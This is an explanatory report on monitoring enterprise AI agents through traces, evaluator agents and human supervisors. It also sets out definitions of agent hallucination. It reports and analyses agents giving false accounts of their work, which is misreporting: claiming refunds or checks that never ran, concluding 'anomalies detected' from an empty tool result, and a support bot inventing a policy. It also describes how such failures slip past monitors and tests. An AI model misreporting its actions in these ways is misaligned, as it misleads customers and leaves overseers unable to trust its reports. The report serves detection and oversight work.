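# Monitoring Enterprise AI Agents for Hallucination and Bias: Observability, Evaluator Agents and Human Supervisors

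## Enterprise AI agents and why their mistakes go unseen

An enterprise AI agent is a language model that a firm has connected to its own software so it can carry out a task over several steps. Firms use agents to answer customers, screen job applicants and operate internal systems such as order databases and expense accounts. The model itself only produces text, so a surrounding program scans that text for *tool calls*, which are structured requests that name a function and its inputs, such as "look up order 4471". The program runs the function, adds the result to the model's input and calls the model again. This repeats until the model writes a final answer.

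Hallucinations and biases are hard to spot in such a system. A hallucination is content that is false or unsupported by the agent's evidence, instructions or tool results. A bias is a systematic difference in how the agent treats people, linked to a protected or irrelevant characteristic such as sex or surname. Neither triggers an error message, and the text is still fluent and polite, so the firm may learn of the problem only when a customer complains.

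### A refund, step by step

Suppose a customer writes to a shop that her headphones arrived broken and asks for a refund. The surrounding program sends the model her message, the shop's instructions and a list of available tools. The first model call produces a tool call to find the order, and the order database returns the item, price and delivery date. A second model call receives this result and requests the refund policy. A third compares the policy with the order and produces a tool call to refund $120 to the customer's card. The payment system returns a confirmation, which a fourth model call turns into a friendly reply. The customer sees only the reply. The stored record of the whole run is a *trace*, and each timed step within it is a *span*.

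Any of these steps can go wrong, and some faults are easy to catch. *Agent System Operations* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a refund in which one agent checks the policy and another submits the request. The first agent labels a field "reason" where the refund software requires "refund_reason_code". The software rejects the request with error code 400, a line marked ERROR appears in the log, and an engineer can fix the fault.

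In the headphones example, the model could also skip the payment request and still write the friendly reply. There would then be no request to reject, so the log would show no error. Advani (2026) calls this *false success* in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*. In one of the paper's examples, an airline agent tells a customer about a $686 refund to her card, but the database has no record of it.

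### What conventional monitoring measures

Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of the company's handbook for engineers who run large services, recommends dashboards that normally include four "golden signals": latency (how long requests take), traffic (how many arrive), errors (how many fail) and saturation (how full the machines are). The false refund message looks normal on all four. It arrives promptly, adds one request to the count and needs no unusual computing power, and the web server marks it with HTTP status code 200, the standard code for a successful request.

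Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* counts a response as an error if it carries the HTTP success code 200 "but coupled with the wrong content". Engineers can apply this definition to an ordinary web page because they know in advance what the page should contain and can write a test for it. An agent writes a new reply each time, so there is no fixed text to test against.

Pandey and Singh (2026), in *FailureAtlas*, divide failures into loud ones, which trip the usual alarms, and silent ones, which return a 200 status code and pass every health check. In a silent failure they encountered themselves, two processes handling the same conversation each read its history, added a turn and wrote the history back, so the second overwrote the first one's turn. The model then answered from an incomplete conversation, while latency, error rates and server health looked normal. Pandey and Singh noticed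 only because a separate test of the answers' content showed the model drifting out of its assigned persona. Both work for a vendor in this field, and their catalogue has five entries, so it shows that such failures exist but is weak evidence of how common they are.

Recording every step does not help much if the monitoring software checks only that each step finished. Wang and colleagues describe a patient who asks a scheduling agent to keep an old appointment until a new one is certain. The agent cancels the old one first and then finds no free slot, yet every tool call returns a success code. In their other example, an expense agent classifies a "sightseeing tour" as a conference activity and reimburses it. The trace differs from that of a correct claim only in the classification decision.

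Advani counted how often agents falsely reported success in public runs of tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers of an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company. The benchmark specifies what the database should contain at the end of each task, so a program can check whether the agent succeeded regardless of what the agent wrote. Of 9,876 runs, 1,730 failed. In 616 of the failures (36% of failures and about 6% of all runs), the agent's last message reported an action that had not taken place. Advani classified the last messages by their wording, and a human check of 200 of them agreed with the classification in 91.5% of cases.

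False success made up between 13% and 79% of failures, depending on the model family. It made up 45% of failures in the airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecoms, where the simulated customer could check the outcome independently. Advani suggests that this check may explain the low figure, though one such setting is too few to be sure. The models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, are no longer the newest. Newer ones may well fail less often, but that does not mean a smaller share of their failures will be hidden.

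Running an agent several times and comparing the results can also miss mistakes. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) gave coding agents 50 tasks, five times each. On 19 of the tasks, GPT-5 submitted a solution in all five runs and was wrong every time. Such tasks accounted for 68% of GPT-5's failed runs and 80% of Llama 4's. A firm that tracked only whether the agent submitted a solution would have recorded perfect reliability on these tasks.

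Benchmarks cannot show how long an error survives in a live system. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) provides some evidence from a personal assistant that runs about 40 scheduled jobs. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 failures during which no automated indicator showed a problem, despite 4,286 unit tests (automatic checks of small pieces of code). The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days, and a person reading the output caught roughly 70% of them. In one, error messages leaked into the material that a model was summarising, and the model turned them into a confident analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Wu included only incidents that the automated checks had missed, so the 70% does not show how people and tests compare in general. The evidence also comes from one person's assistant, which is very different from a system in a bank's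 call centre.

### Why testing before release is not enough

To find mistakes before its customers do, a firm can write a few hundred test questions with known answers, run the agent on them and release it if the score is high enough. Such tests are worth running, but they cover less than they seem to. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, points out that testers mostly work in controlled environments that leave out the variety of real use. A model can also give different outputs for the same input, so an agent that passes a test one day may fail it the next, even if nothing has changed.

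The conditions an agent works under do change. Customers ask about a product that went on sale last week. Someone rewrites the returns policy but leaves the old version where the agent can still find it. A supplier renames a field, as in the refund above. The company that hosts the model may update it, or route requests to a smaller variant, without telling anyone. Pandey and Singh include these unannounced model changes in their scheme but could not document any case to their own standard of evidence, so it is unclear how often such changes cause harm.

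Rao and colleagues therefore separate *operational* monitoring, which checks whether the service stays up and consistent, from *functionality* monitoring, which checks whether the system still works as intended. Conventional tools handle operational monitoring, but the report describes best practices, validated methods and even common terminology for functionality monitoring as still at an early stage.

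Mistakes are hard to detect in large part because live outputs come without a *ground truth*, the known right answer for a case. tau2-bench provides one for every task, but a real customer's request has none. A program can recover part of it, for example by checking whether the payment system holds a $120 refund in the customer's name. Whether the shop *should* have granted the refund depends on its policy, the photographs she sent, and perhaps a judgement on which two experienced employees would disagree. With job applicants, the firm may never learn the truth because it does not see how the people it rejected would have performed.

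### Two errors that customers brought to light

In April 2025, users of Cursor, a programming assistant from the company Anysphere, were logged out when they switched between devices. Those who asked customer support received an email from "Sam", which said the logouts were expected under a new login policy. The email described one device per subscription as "a core security feature", according to eWeek. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) reported that Sam was a bot and that the policy did not exist. Users compared notes on Hacker News and Reddit, and reports of cancelled subscriptions followed. The cofounder Michael Truell then corrected the statement on Reddit, writing "We have no such policy" (quoted in PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*). The correction took three hours, according to CX Network.

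None of these accounts mentions an internal alarm. Anysphere's employees knew their own login rules, but apparently nobody checked the email against them before it went out. The false answer also made a real fault harder to find. Truell said that the company was investigating a bug behind the logouts, and a customer who believed Sam had no reason to report a bug. Sam only answered email, but an agent with access to the payment system could have done more than misinform people.

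An older error took much longer to surface. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares and read that customers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. Another page of the site ruled out applications after travel. The error came to light because Moffatt applied for the money and sent the airline a screenshot. In February 2023, almost three months after the conversation, an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt C$812.02 and rejected the airline's suggestion that it was not liable for what its chatbot told people. Air Canada never disclosed how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model.

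A German court has since ruled similarly on generated text. Heaton (2026), in *You can't blame the AI*, reports that on 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for false claims linking two publishers to scams in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. Google had argued that users could check the sources themselves. Firms should probably not expect that argument to protect them when their own agents are wrong.

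### Four rates that describe a detector

A firm that does not want to rely on complaints needs something that examines outputs and flags the bad ones. This could be a simple rule or an *evaluator agent*, an automated system that scores the runs of other agents. Either way, four numbers describe the results. Suppose that an agent handles 1,000 refund conversations, an evaluator agent flags some of them, and people then carefully check all 1,000. The counts below are invented, though the share of bad outputs is close to the 6% in Advani's data.

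| | Bad outputs | Good outputs | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 48 | 94 | 142 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 846 | 858 |
| All | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all outputs that are bad before any checking (60 of 1,000, or 6%). The *detection rate*, also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of bad outputs that the evaluator flags (48 of 60, or 80%). The *false-alarm rate* is the share of good outputs that the evaluator flags (94 of 940, or 10%). *Alert precision* is the share of flagged outputs that are bad (48 of 142, or 34%).

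It is easy to read a 10% false-alarm rate as meaning that nine alerts in ten are right. Here two in three are wrong, because good outputs outnumber bad ones by almost sixteen to one. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

alert precision = *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Let the agent improve until only 1% of its outputs are bad, keep the same evaluator, and precision drops to 7.5%.

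In live use, the 12 bad outputs that the evaluator missed would not show up in a firm's alerts. The firm can work out alert precision by looking through those alerts, but to learn the detection rate it must also have people read a sample of the outputs that raised none. Otherwise it cannot tell a broken evaluator from a flawless agent, because either can result in no alerts. Wu's system was an extreme case, in which 67 automatic checks ran an empty piece of code for months and passed every time. Wu found out only after planting a violation to test a new check and getting no alarm.

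### From record to response

Catching the missing $120 refund takes four steps. First, software must record the run in enough detail to show that the agent sent no payment request. An evaluator agent must then score that record and mark the reply as unsupported. The score must trigger an alert that reaches a *supervisor*, the human who can correct, stop or approve the agent's work. The supervisor must then respond, preferably before the customer relies on the reply.

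Wang and colleagues offer some evidence on how much timing matters. They ran an agent on 32 small business tasks, three times each, with a fault planted in 72 of the 96 runs. When repair began only after a run ended, the final state was correct in 99% of runs, but half of the runs included an unsafe operation, such as a change to the wrong customer's order, that no later repair could undo. When a detector interrupted the agent midway, the share of runs without an unsafe operation rose from 50% to 87.5%. The detector caught all 72 faults and raised no false alarms, but this is much easier with planted faults in small workflows than with real customers. Software also made the repairs within the run, whereas a human supervisor has to notice the alert, read the trace and decide what to do, by which time the agent may be several steps further on.

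## Observability: what the record of an agent's run contains

Observability is the ability to work out what a running system did, and why, from recorded data. For an AI agent, that data is mainly the trace. If the shop in the headphones example has good observability, an engineer can open the trace a week later and find the model's message to the customer about a $120 refund but no request for the payment.

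*Monitoring* is narrower and means watching measures chosen in advance, such as the four golden signals. *What Is AI Observability?* (Imoh, 2026), a guide for developers, contrasts seeing whether a request worked with tracking every step behind the response. *Evaluation* means judging quality, as when a person or program compares the false refund message with the record and marks it as unsupported. A *guardrail* is a check that can block an agent's action before it takes effect, for instance by holding the message back until the payment system confirms a refund.

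### How a trace is built

A trace is a tree of spans. Each span has a name, a start and end time, its own identifier, an identifier shared by every span in the run, and the identifier of its *parent*, the span it ran inside. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows the usual tree for an agent. An `invoke_agent` span covers the whole run and contains a `chat` span for each model call and an `execute_tool` span for each tool call.

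Here is such a trace for the headphones run in which the model skipped the payment, with invented timings and token counts. (A token is a word or part of a word, and model vendors charge by the token.)

| Span | Seconds | Tokens in | Tokens out | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | 4.6 | | | The whole run |
| – `chat` | 1.2 | 900 | 40 | Requests the order |
| – `execute_tool find_order` | 0.2 | | | Headphones, $120, delivered Monday |
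| – `chat` | 1.1 | 1,050 | 35 | Requests the refund policy |
| – `execute_tool get_policy` | 0.1 | | | Full refund for goods that arrive broken |
| – `chat` | 1.9 | 1,600 | 120 | "We have refunded $120 to your card" |

All six spans ended normally. The only sign of the fault is that no `execute_tool` span for the payment comes before the reply.

The input grows with each model call because the program resends the whole history. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, 3,550 input tokens and 195 output tokens cost about 1.4 cents.

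OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists fields that a `chat` span can hold besides token counts, including the agent's instructions, the messages sent to the model, the model's output, the definitions of the tools it could call, and an identifier that links model calls in the same conversation. A search of a document collection gets its own `retrieval` span. The conventions also include separate fields for the name of the model the firm requested and the name of the model that answered. A mismatch can expose the unannounced model changes that Pandey and Singh worried about, but the names still match if the host updates a model without renaming it.

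### The OpenTelemetry conventions and their status

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises *telemetry*, the data software sends out about its own operation. It provides a protocol for moving this data between systems and publishes *semantic conventions*, which are agreed names and meanings for the fields. For example, `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` is the number of tokens in a model's input. With agreed names, a firm can change its monitoring vendor without rewriting every query, and one evaluator agent can find tool results in traces from many agents.

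Firms already use the conventions for generative AI, though these are unfinished and officially in "Development". In June 2026 OpenTelemetry moved them to their own repository. According to a newsletter from the monitoring vendor Datadog (2026), this lets the responsible group make changes without waiting for the main release cycle. Boyu Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, found that the new repository still had no official release on 21 August. Work was continuing in November, when OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) described an experiment in which AI agents write the code that records what other AI software does, and engineers review the result.

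Field names have changed between versions. Greptime (2026), another vendor, reports that version 1.37 replaced `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`, version 1.38 added evaluation results, and version 1.40 added the retrieval span. A dashboard that searches new traces for an old name finds no data and shows zero rather than an error. In a 2026 conference talk, Groves, an engineer at Datadog, described teams that believed they were sending data in the 1.37 format but were sending an older or non-standard one.

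Vendors are adopting the standard anyway. Smith (2026) reports in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* that Anthropic added a public beta of OpenTelemetry trace export to its developer platform in October. Boyu Wang advises noting which version of the field names the firm's software emits and testing it against the tools that read them.

### How an evaluation score joins the trace

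An evaluation score enters the trace as an *event*, a small record that software can attach to a span. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* names this event `gen_ai.evaluation.result`. The event must include the name of the measure and can also include a number, a label and a written explanation. For the false refund message, an evaluator agent might record the measure "Faithfulness", the score 0, the label "fail" and the explanation "The reply confirms a refund, but the trace contains no payment request."

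The evaluator should attach the event to the span it judged, here the last `chat` span. If it does not have the span's identifier, it can give the identifier of the model's response, and other software can later match the event to the span. This is useful when the evaluator runs some time after the agent has finished.

The event includes a label because a score of 1 can mean "relevant" in one evaluation system and "not relevant" in another. None of the event's published fields holds the judge model or the prompt behind the score, so a firm that changes either should record the change itself. Otherwise, if the new judge is stricter, the firm may wrongly conclude that the agent has become worse. The standard also doesn't check whether a score is right. As Boyu Wang points out, OpenTelemetry only carries the result that an evaluator produces.

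### The Chiller 6 trace

*Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026) includes a real trace that exposes a false answer. The team, from IBM and Columbia University, created Trajel, a dataset of 225 annotated traces of agents that handle questions about industrial equipment. In this trace, a user asks whether the condenser water flow of Chiller 6, a cooling machine, showed any anomalies in the week of 27 April 2020. Several agents work on the question in turn.

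| Step | Agent | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data download | Download the week's sensor history | Path of a saved file |
| 2 | Data download | List the sensors in the file | Water flow sensor is present |
| 3 | Time series analytics | Run anomaly detection on that sensor | *(empty)* |
| 4 | Summarisation | Write the final answer | "Yes, anomalies were detected" |

The final answer is one sentence that names the right machine, sensor, week and site. It gives no time or reading for the anomaly, which might make a careful engineer suspicious, but otherwise it looks correct. The trace shows that the anomaly tool returned an empty string, so the summarising agent had no results to summarise, even though its written reasoning begins "Based on the results".

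Badave and colleagues define a step as *s*ₜ = (*a*ₜ, *τ*ₜ, *α*ₜ, *ω*ₜ), where *a* is the agent, *τ* its written thought, *α* its action and *ω* the observation that came back. The evidence available at step *t* is the set of all earlier observations:

*E*ₜ = {*ω*₁, …, *ω*ₜ₋₁}.

At step 4 this set contains a file path, a list of sensor names and an empty string. None of them implies an anomaly, so the answer is unsupported.

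The agent's answer could still be true. Badave and colleagues treat the empty result as a silent tool failure and class the answer as both a procedural and a factual hallucination, two of the five types in their scheme. The trace supports the procedural label, because the agent claimed to have finished a check that produced no result. It does not show whether the water flow was normal that week. To find out, someone would have to run the tool again on the sensor data, but the trace contains only the path of a file in a temporary folder, and that file may no longer exist.

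The trace's layout could also cause errors in automated checking. The final answer is in the "observation" field of step 4, where tool results normally go, so a program that collects every observation as evidence would count the false claim as evidence for itself.

### What a trace leaves open

The expense agent that reimbursed a sightseeing tour left a complete and accurate record of a wrong decision. A trace shows what an agent did, but a reader also needs the firm's policy to judge whether the action was right.

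The written "thought" in a trace is also not guaranteed to describe what led to the action, because the model generates it the same way it generates its answer. In the Chiller 6 trace, the thought refers to results that did not exist. A screening agent might reject an applicant because of her surname but write that she lacked experience, and the trace would then contain only the stated reason. OpenTelemetry's spans do not solve this because, as Boyu Wang notes, they do not expose a model's private reasoning.

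A missing span does not prove that a step was skipped, because spans appear only where someone has added code to record them. Some firms send all their model calls through a *gateway*, a single program that forwards them to the vendors. The gateway can record those calls, but not the tools that the agent runs locally. If the shop's payment tool has no recording code, a real refund and a skipped one leave the same trace. OpenTelemetry made a similar point in a November 2026 blog post, which said that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. The shop should check the payment system before concluding that the agent paid nothing.

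Retrieved documents are especially easy to lose. Suppose an agent tells a customer in March that she has 60 days to return a coat, and the policy page in May gives 30. The agent may have invented the figure or read an old page that someone has since corrected. If the trace contains the retrieved text, an engineer can tell within a minute which happened and whether to fix the agent or the website. If it contains only the name of the document collection, the firm may never find out. A firm that does not want to copy every document into its traces can store version numbers instead, as long as it keeps the old versions.

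### Privacy, storage and sampling

A checker needs prompts and tool results most, but OpenTelemetry warns that messages are likely to contain customers' personal data and makes recording them optional. By default, OpenTelemetry records model names, token counts and durations. It records prompts, tool arguments and tool results only if a firm turns on content capture. With the default settings, the Chiller 6 trace would show only successful steps, and nobody could see that one of the results was empty.

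A firm that wants to find hallucinations therefore has to record content and protect it. OpenTelemetry has an optional event that stores inputs and outputs separately from the trace, so a firm could delete them sooner and let fewer people read them. Software can also mask names and card numbers before storage, but masking can fail. In August 2026, Datadog (2026) reported a fix to an OpenTelemetry masking component that had applied its patterns in random order. Where two patterns overlapped, the component could mask text on one run and leave the same text readable on the next.

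Storing traces costs money, so many firms keep only a sample. The simplest method is *random sampling*. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 runs a day and the firm keeps 2% of them. If 6% of runs are bad, about 12 of the 200 stored traces will be bad, which is enough for a rough estimate of the rate. But a rare fault that affects only five runs a day has about a 10% chance of appearing in that day's sample (1 − 0.98⁵). And when a customer complains about a particular answer, there is a 98% chance that the firm didn't keep the trace.

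*Triggered sampling*, which engineers call tail-based sampling, decides whether to keep a run after it has finished. It keeps runs with an error or an unusual delay, plus a small random share of the rest. Datadog describes one such set-up that reduces exported trace volume by about 98%. This works well for crashes and slow tools, but a fluent false answer meets neither condition.

Suppose that 100 of the 10,000 runs meet a condition, and the firm keeps the traces of all 100 and a random 1% of the other 9,900, for a total of 199. If 20 of the runs that meet the condition and 600 of the others are bad, the firm stores 26 bad traces and discards 594. Bad runs then make up 13% of the stored traces but 6.2% of all runs. An analyst can correct for this by counting each randomly kept trace as 100 runs, but only if the firm recorded why it kept each trace.

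A firm could also keep every run that gets a low evaluation score. The evaluator agent would then have to score every run before the sampler decides what to keep, and that may cost more than the storage it saves. Even this would do little to reveal bias, which usually shows only when someone compares many runs. If 300 applicants belong to a small group, a 1% sample keeps only about three of them.

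### Reading a long run while it is still going

When an agent works for hours, its trace can become too long for a supervisor to read. In *Parsing the Stream*, a September 2026 paper from Salesforce, Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined 12 of their own working sessions with an agent. The traces totalled 112 MB, and the median trace was about 6 million tokens, more than any model in their set-up could take in at once.

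Their software reads the trace as it grows. It adds each new event to a permanent ledger and updates a summary of the run's current state: the goal, the tool calls still waiting for a result, the files the agent has touched, the costs so far and facts taken from tool results. It uses this state to produce a short page for the human observer, with links to the original events. The page also shows how far into the run it reaches and how many records the software could not read. When a later event changes the meaning of an earlier one, the software writes a new version of its account and marks the old one as superseded. For example, it can recognise an interrupted turn only when the next turn begins.

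Adding up costs took care because the raw traces repeated the same token count on several records, and a simple sum overstated the tokens by as much as 3.49 times.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp also devised a test of whether a trace is readable. It has six types of question that an observer might ask during a run:

- What did the user last ask for?
- How many turns have there been?
- Which tool has the agent used most?
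- Which files has it touched?
- What was the last error?
- Which tool calls are still waiting for a result?

A language model stands in for the human reader and receives the last 100,000 characters of the raw trace, a condensed log of the whole run, or the compiled page. A program derives the correct answers from the ledger and grades the responses by matching text, without a judge.

Sonnet 5 scored 0.48 out of 1 with the raw trace and 0.87 with the compiled page. The page also cut the model's input across the 12 sessions from 779,000 tokens to 57,000, and the cost from $2.37 to $0.42. Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, scored 0.85 with the page, well above Sonnet 5's score with the raw trace. With the condensed log, Sonnet 5 scored higher than with the raw trace but 0.25 lower than with the page. Most of the gain came from questions about the whole run. When asked which files the agent had touched,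 models given the raw trace scored between 0.13 and 0.20, because most of the answer lay outside the part they received, while models given the page scored about 1.

The accuracy figures overstate how well the page works, because Pakhomov and Nijkamp designed the questions and the page together, and the page displays the answers under matching headings. They acknowledge this and consider the savings in tokens and cost the result most likely to carry over to other systems, provided the page covers what the observer wants to know. The question about waiting tool calls measured very little, since the answer was "none" in 11 of the 12 sessions. No human took the test, and the paper does not cover masking personal data.

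The choice of questions is a bigger limitation for a supervisor looking for hallucinations, because all six are about what happened in the run and none is about whether the agent's statements have support. A page that scored perfectly on them could still omit the empty result in step 3 of the Chiller 6 trace.

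## What counts as a hallucination in an agent's work

Reviewers can check an agent's statements for *factuality*, which is agreement with the world, or for *faithfulness*, which is agreement with the sources and instructions the agent received. A statement can meet one standard and fail the other. For example, if a shop has cut its return period from 60 days to 30 but left the old policy page where the agent can find it, an agent that tells a customer 60 days based on that page is faithful to its source but factually wrong.

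| | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by what the agent read | Reads the new page, says 30 days | Reads the old page, says 60 days |
| Unsupported | Reads nothing, says 30 days | Reads nothing, says 60 days |

If an agent reads the old page and says 60 days, its answer is faithful to its source but wrong. The customer who relies on it loses her refund, just as she would if the agent had made the number up, but the shop can fix the problem by deleting the page. An agent that says 30 days without reading anything is right by chance, so nobody complains, and it may well keep saying 30 days after the next policy change. The answer about Chiller 6 may also have been true by chance.

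*From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (Qiu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats agents' hallucinations as failures of faithfulness. This definition is practical because a trace contains what the agent read but not the state of the world. But customers care whether the answer is true, so a firm should count both false and unsupported content and record which it found.

### Trajel's definition

Badave and colleagues put their definition of a hallucination into symbols. Let *g*ₜ be what the agent generates at step *t*, either its written thought or its action. *E*ₜ is the evidence so far, *K* is the task specification (goals, constraints and allowed scope), and role(*a*ₜ) is the job of the agent that takes the step. The step contains a hallucination if

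*g*ₜ ⊭ *E*ₜ  or  *g*ₜ ⊭ *K*  or  *g*ₜ ⊭ role(*a*ₜ).

The symbol ⊭ means "is not consistent with". A step is consistent only if the evidence contains or implies every entity, value and claim in it, and the step satisfies any constraints. If an agent gives a delivery date that its evidence neither contains nor implies, the date is a hallucination even if nothing contradicts it.

Taken literally, the formula would treat an agent's first lookup of order 4471 as a hallucination, even though the customer supplied the number. No tool has returned anything yet, so *E*₁ is empty and implies nothing about the order. A workable reading is that facts need support from either the tool results or the request, while actions must follow the task's rules and the agent's role. General knowledge also needs an exemption, since few people would call it a hallucination if an agent mentioned that 25 December is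 a public holiday, although no tool result contains that fact.

### The five types

Badave and colleagues distinguish five types of hallucination, and a single step can contain several. The examples here come from an imaginary shop.

| Type | Example | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | The order database gives a price of $120, and the agent writes $210 | The step and the correct data |
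| Referential | The agent cites "the photo you sent", but the customer sent none | The earlier steps |
| Logical | The agent finds that a coat arrived 12 days ago and that returns are open for 30 days, then concludes that it is too late | The earlier steps |
| Procedural | The agent says it has refunded the customer but never sent the payment request | The earlier steps and the prescribed workflow |
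| Scope | A delivery agent grants a discount that only the sales agent may offer | All of this, plus each agent's role |

A scope hallucination can be perfectly accurate. The discount may exist and the customer may qualify for it, but the wrong agent promised it.

Human reviewers assigned 247 of these labels to Trajel's runs. Procedural hallucinations made up 38.5%, factual 26.3%, scope 19.8%, logical 8.5% and referential 6.9%. The runs came from simulated industrial tasks in a single software framework, so a company's mix could be quite different. Procedural and scope hallucinations together account for 58% of the labels, and a checker that sees only the agent's reply has no good way to recognise either. A checker can recognise a factual hallucination from a single step, but it also needs the correct data, which live traffic often lacks.

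Of the hallucinated runs, 48.7% had more than one type of hallucination. The missing refund is both procedural and factual, and so is the Chiller 6 answer.

The prompt for Trajel's automated judge defines two of the types differently. It defines a referential hallucination as a mention of something that does not exist, rather than something absent from the earlier steps. It defines a scope hallucination as an answer to a different question or a change of target. An agent that looks up the wrong customer's order has changed the target, but it may still be doing its own job. Two teams using Trajel's types could therefore get different counts if they follow different definitions.

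### Sorting by stage instead

Qiu and colleagues sort agent hallucinations by the stage of the work in which they arise. Their HaluCheck dataset has three types:

- In a *planning* hallucination, the agent invents a premise and acts on it. One agent has to find a film starring Rob Jenkins and decides to try Australian productions first because he is Australian, though nothing in the task supports that priority.
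- In a *tool-use* hallucination, the agent invents a tool or parameter, puts an input in the wrong place, or passes an input that does not fit the task.
- In a *perception* hallucination, the agent calls the right tool but misreads, distorts or omits part of the result. In one example a database returns an author's ID as 5 and the agent reports 8.

Sorting by stage helps an engineer find the fault, while Trajel's types help a firm decide what information to give the checker. The categories in the two schemes do not match exactly. The misread ID would be factual in Trajel, but HaluCheck has no obvious place for an accurate statement by the wrong agent. The missing refund is also hard to classify by stage, because the agent made no tool call and had no result to misread. It probably belongs under planning, since the agent assumed the payment had gone through.

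Deliberately planting a hallucination in an agent's run does not always produce a clear case of one. Qiu and colleagues made their examples by altering one turn of a real agent run and then adjusting the later turns to match. When they checked samples by hand, 92% of the alterations to agent runs were valid in English and 84% in Chinese, compared with about 98% of the alterations to ordinary factual texts.

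### Hard cases

*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler rule, under which a run is hallucinated if its final answer differs from the known correct answer. This rule is easy to apply, and annotators initially agreed on 98.9% of these judgements, compared with 81.9% for the category of hallucination and 77.9% for the step responsible. But it requires a known correct answer for every task, and it gives different results from Trajel's definition in several cases that any firm will meet.

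A stock system might report four pairs of headphones when the shelf is empty, leading the agent to tell a customer they are in stock. Whether this is a hallucination is unclear under Trajel's definitions. Its formula mentions only evidence, task and role, so the statement passes, but its factual type covers any claim that the correct data contradict. Badave and colleagues avoid the conflict by assuming that tools return faithful results, which a shop cannot assume about its own stock system. AgentHallu has a subcategory for incorrect retrieved context, so a wrong final answer would count as a hallucination. It is most useful to classify the agent's statement as factually wrong but faithful to the evidence, because a better model would have made the same error. If the agent had also read a note saying the headphones were sold out and ignored it, the statement would be unfaithful too.

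A guess stated as fact is unfaithful to the agent's evidence, even if the guess is reasonable and turns out to be right. For example, an agent without tracking data might tell a customer that her parcel will arrive on Thursday, because most parcels take two days. If the agent had evidence for the two days, it could say, "Most parcels take two days, so it will probably arrive on Thursday." Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, argued that models should never make up facts, but that attempts which might fail are useful in work such as coding. A coding agent can run its guess to see whether it works, whereas the customer would rely on the delivery date without being able to test it first.

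Omitting a caveat is a hallucination if it leaves the agent's statement unsupported. If the policy allows returns within 30 days for unworn coats, it does not support the statement "you can return the coat within 30 days", which drops the condition. If the agent instead leaves out that refunds take ten days to arrive, its reply is incomplete, but everything in it is still supported. Trajel's formula would not count this second omission as a hallucination, because it tests only what the agent generated. HaluCheck's perception type includes omitted results, so the same reply could count as hallucinated under that definition.

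When an agent says it has finished a step that it skipped, the claim is a hallucination under almost any definition. The exception is AgentHallu's rule, which does not count the claim if the final outcome is correct. For example, an agent might report a fraud check it never ran, then refund a customer who was honest anyway. The run passes, and the shop doesn't discover the problem until a dishonest customer asks for a refund. It is less clear whether an agent hallucinates when it skips a step without claiming to have done it. Trajel counts this as a procedural hallucination, but a firm may prefer to log it as a breach of procedure, since the agent made no false statement and the payment software could block refunds that haven't been checked.

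A poor choice of tool should not count as a hallucination if the agent is honest about it. For example, an agent might search the public web for a shop's returns policy when the shop has a policy database, and tell the customer where it looked. Trajel's judge prompt excludes cases where an agent uses an available but suboptimal tool or correctly reports a limitation, but AgentHallu lists irrelevant or incorrect tools among its causes of hallucination. Badave and colleagues found runs with the wrong tool particularly hard to judge when the tool led to the right answer by coincidence.

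These choices change the measured rate a good deal. Suppose that people check 1,000 conversations and find 80 with one of these problems each, in these invented numbers:

| Problem | Conversations | Unsupported | False |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated wrong data from a tool | 20 | No | Yes |
| Guess stated as fact, turned out right | 10 | Yes | No |
| Guess stated as fact, turned out wrong | 5 | Yes | Yes |
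| Left out a condition the customer did not meet | 12 | Yes | Yes |
| Claimed a step it had skipped | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Poor but honest choice of tool | 25 | No | No |

The hallucination rate is 3.5% if the firm counts unsupported statements, 4.5% if it counts false ones and 5.5% if it counts both. If it also includes the poor tool choices, the rate is 8%. The gap between the broad and narrow counts was larger in Advani's data, where 17.5% of runs failed but only about 6% ended in false success.

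### A rate of what?

A firm that has settled on a definition must still choose a denominator, such as runs or steps. Badave and colleagues report that human reviewers found a hallucination in 68.3% of Trajel's runs. That is a rate per run, and longer runs give an agent more chances to hallucinate. If each step had an independent 2% chance of a hallucination, 18% of ten-step runs would contain at least one (1 − 0.98¹⁰). In AgentHallu, 443 of 693 runs (64%) are hallucinated, but this is weak evidence of how often agents hallucinate because Liu and colleagues deliberately kept the difficult runs and dropped any on which four judge models fully agreed.

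The hallucination rates that appear in news about new models often come from a test called AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, designed it to measure whether a model can recall facts and abstain when it does not know them. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the formula:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted).

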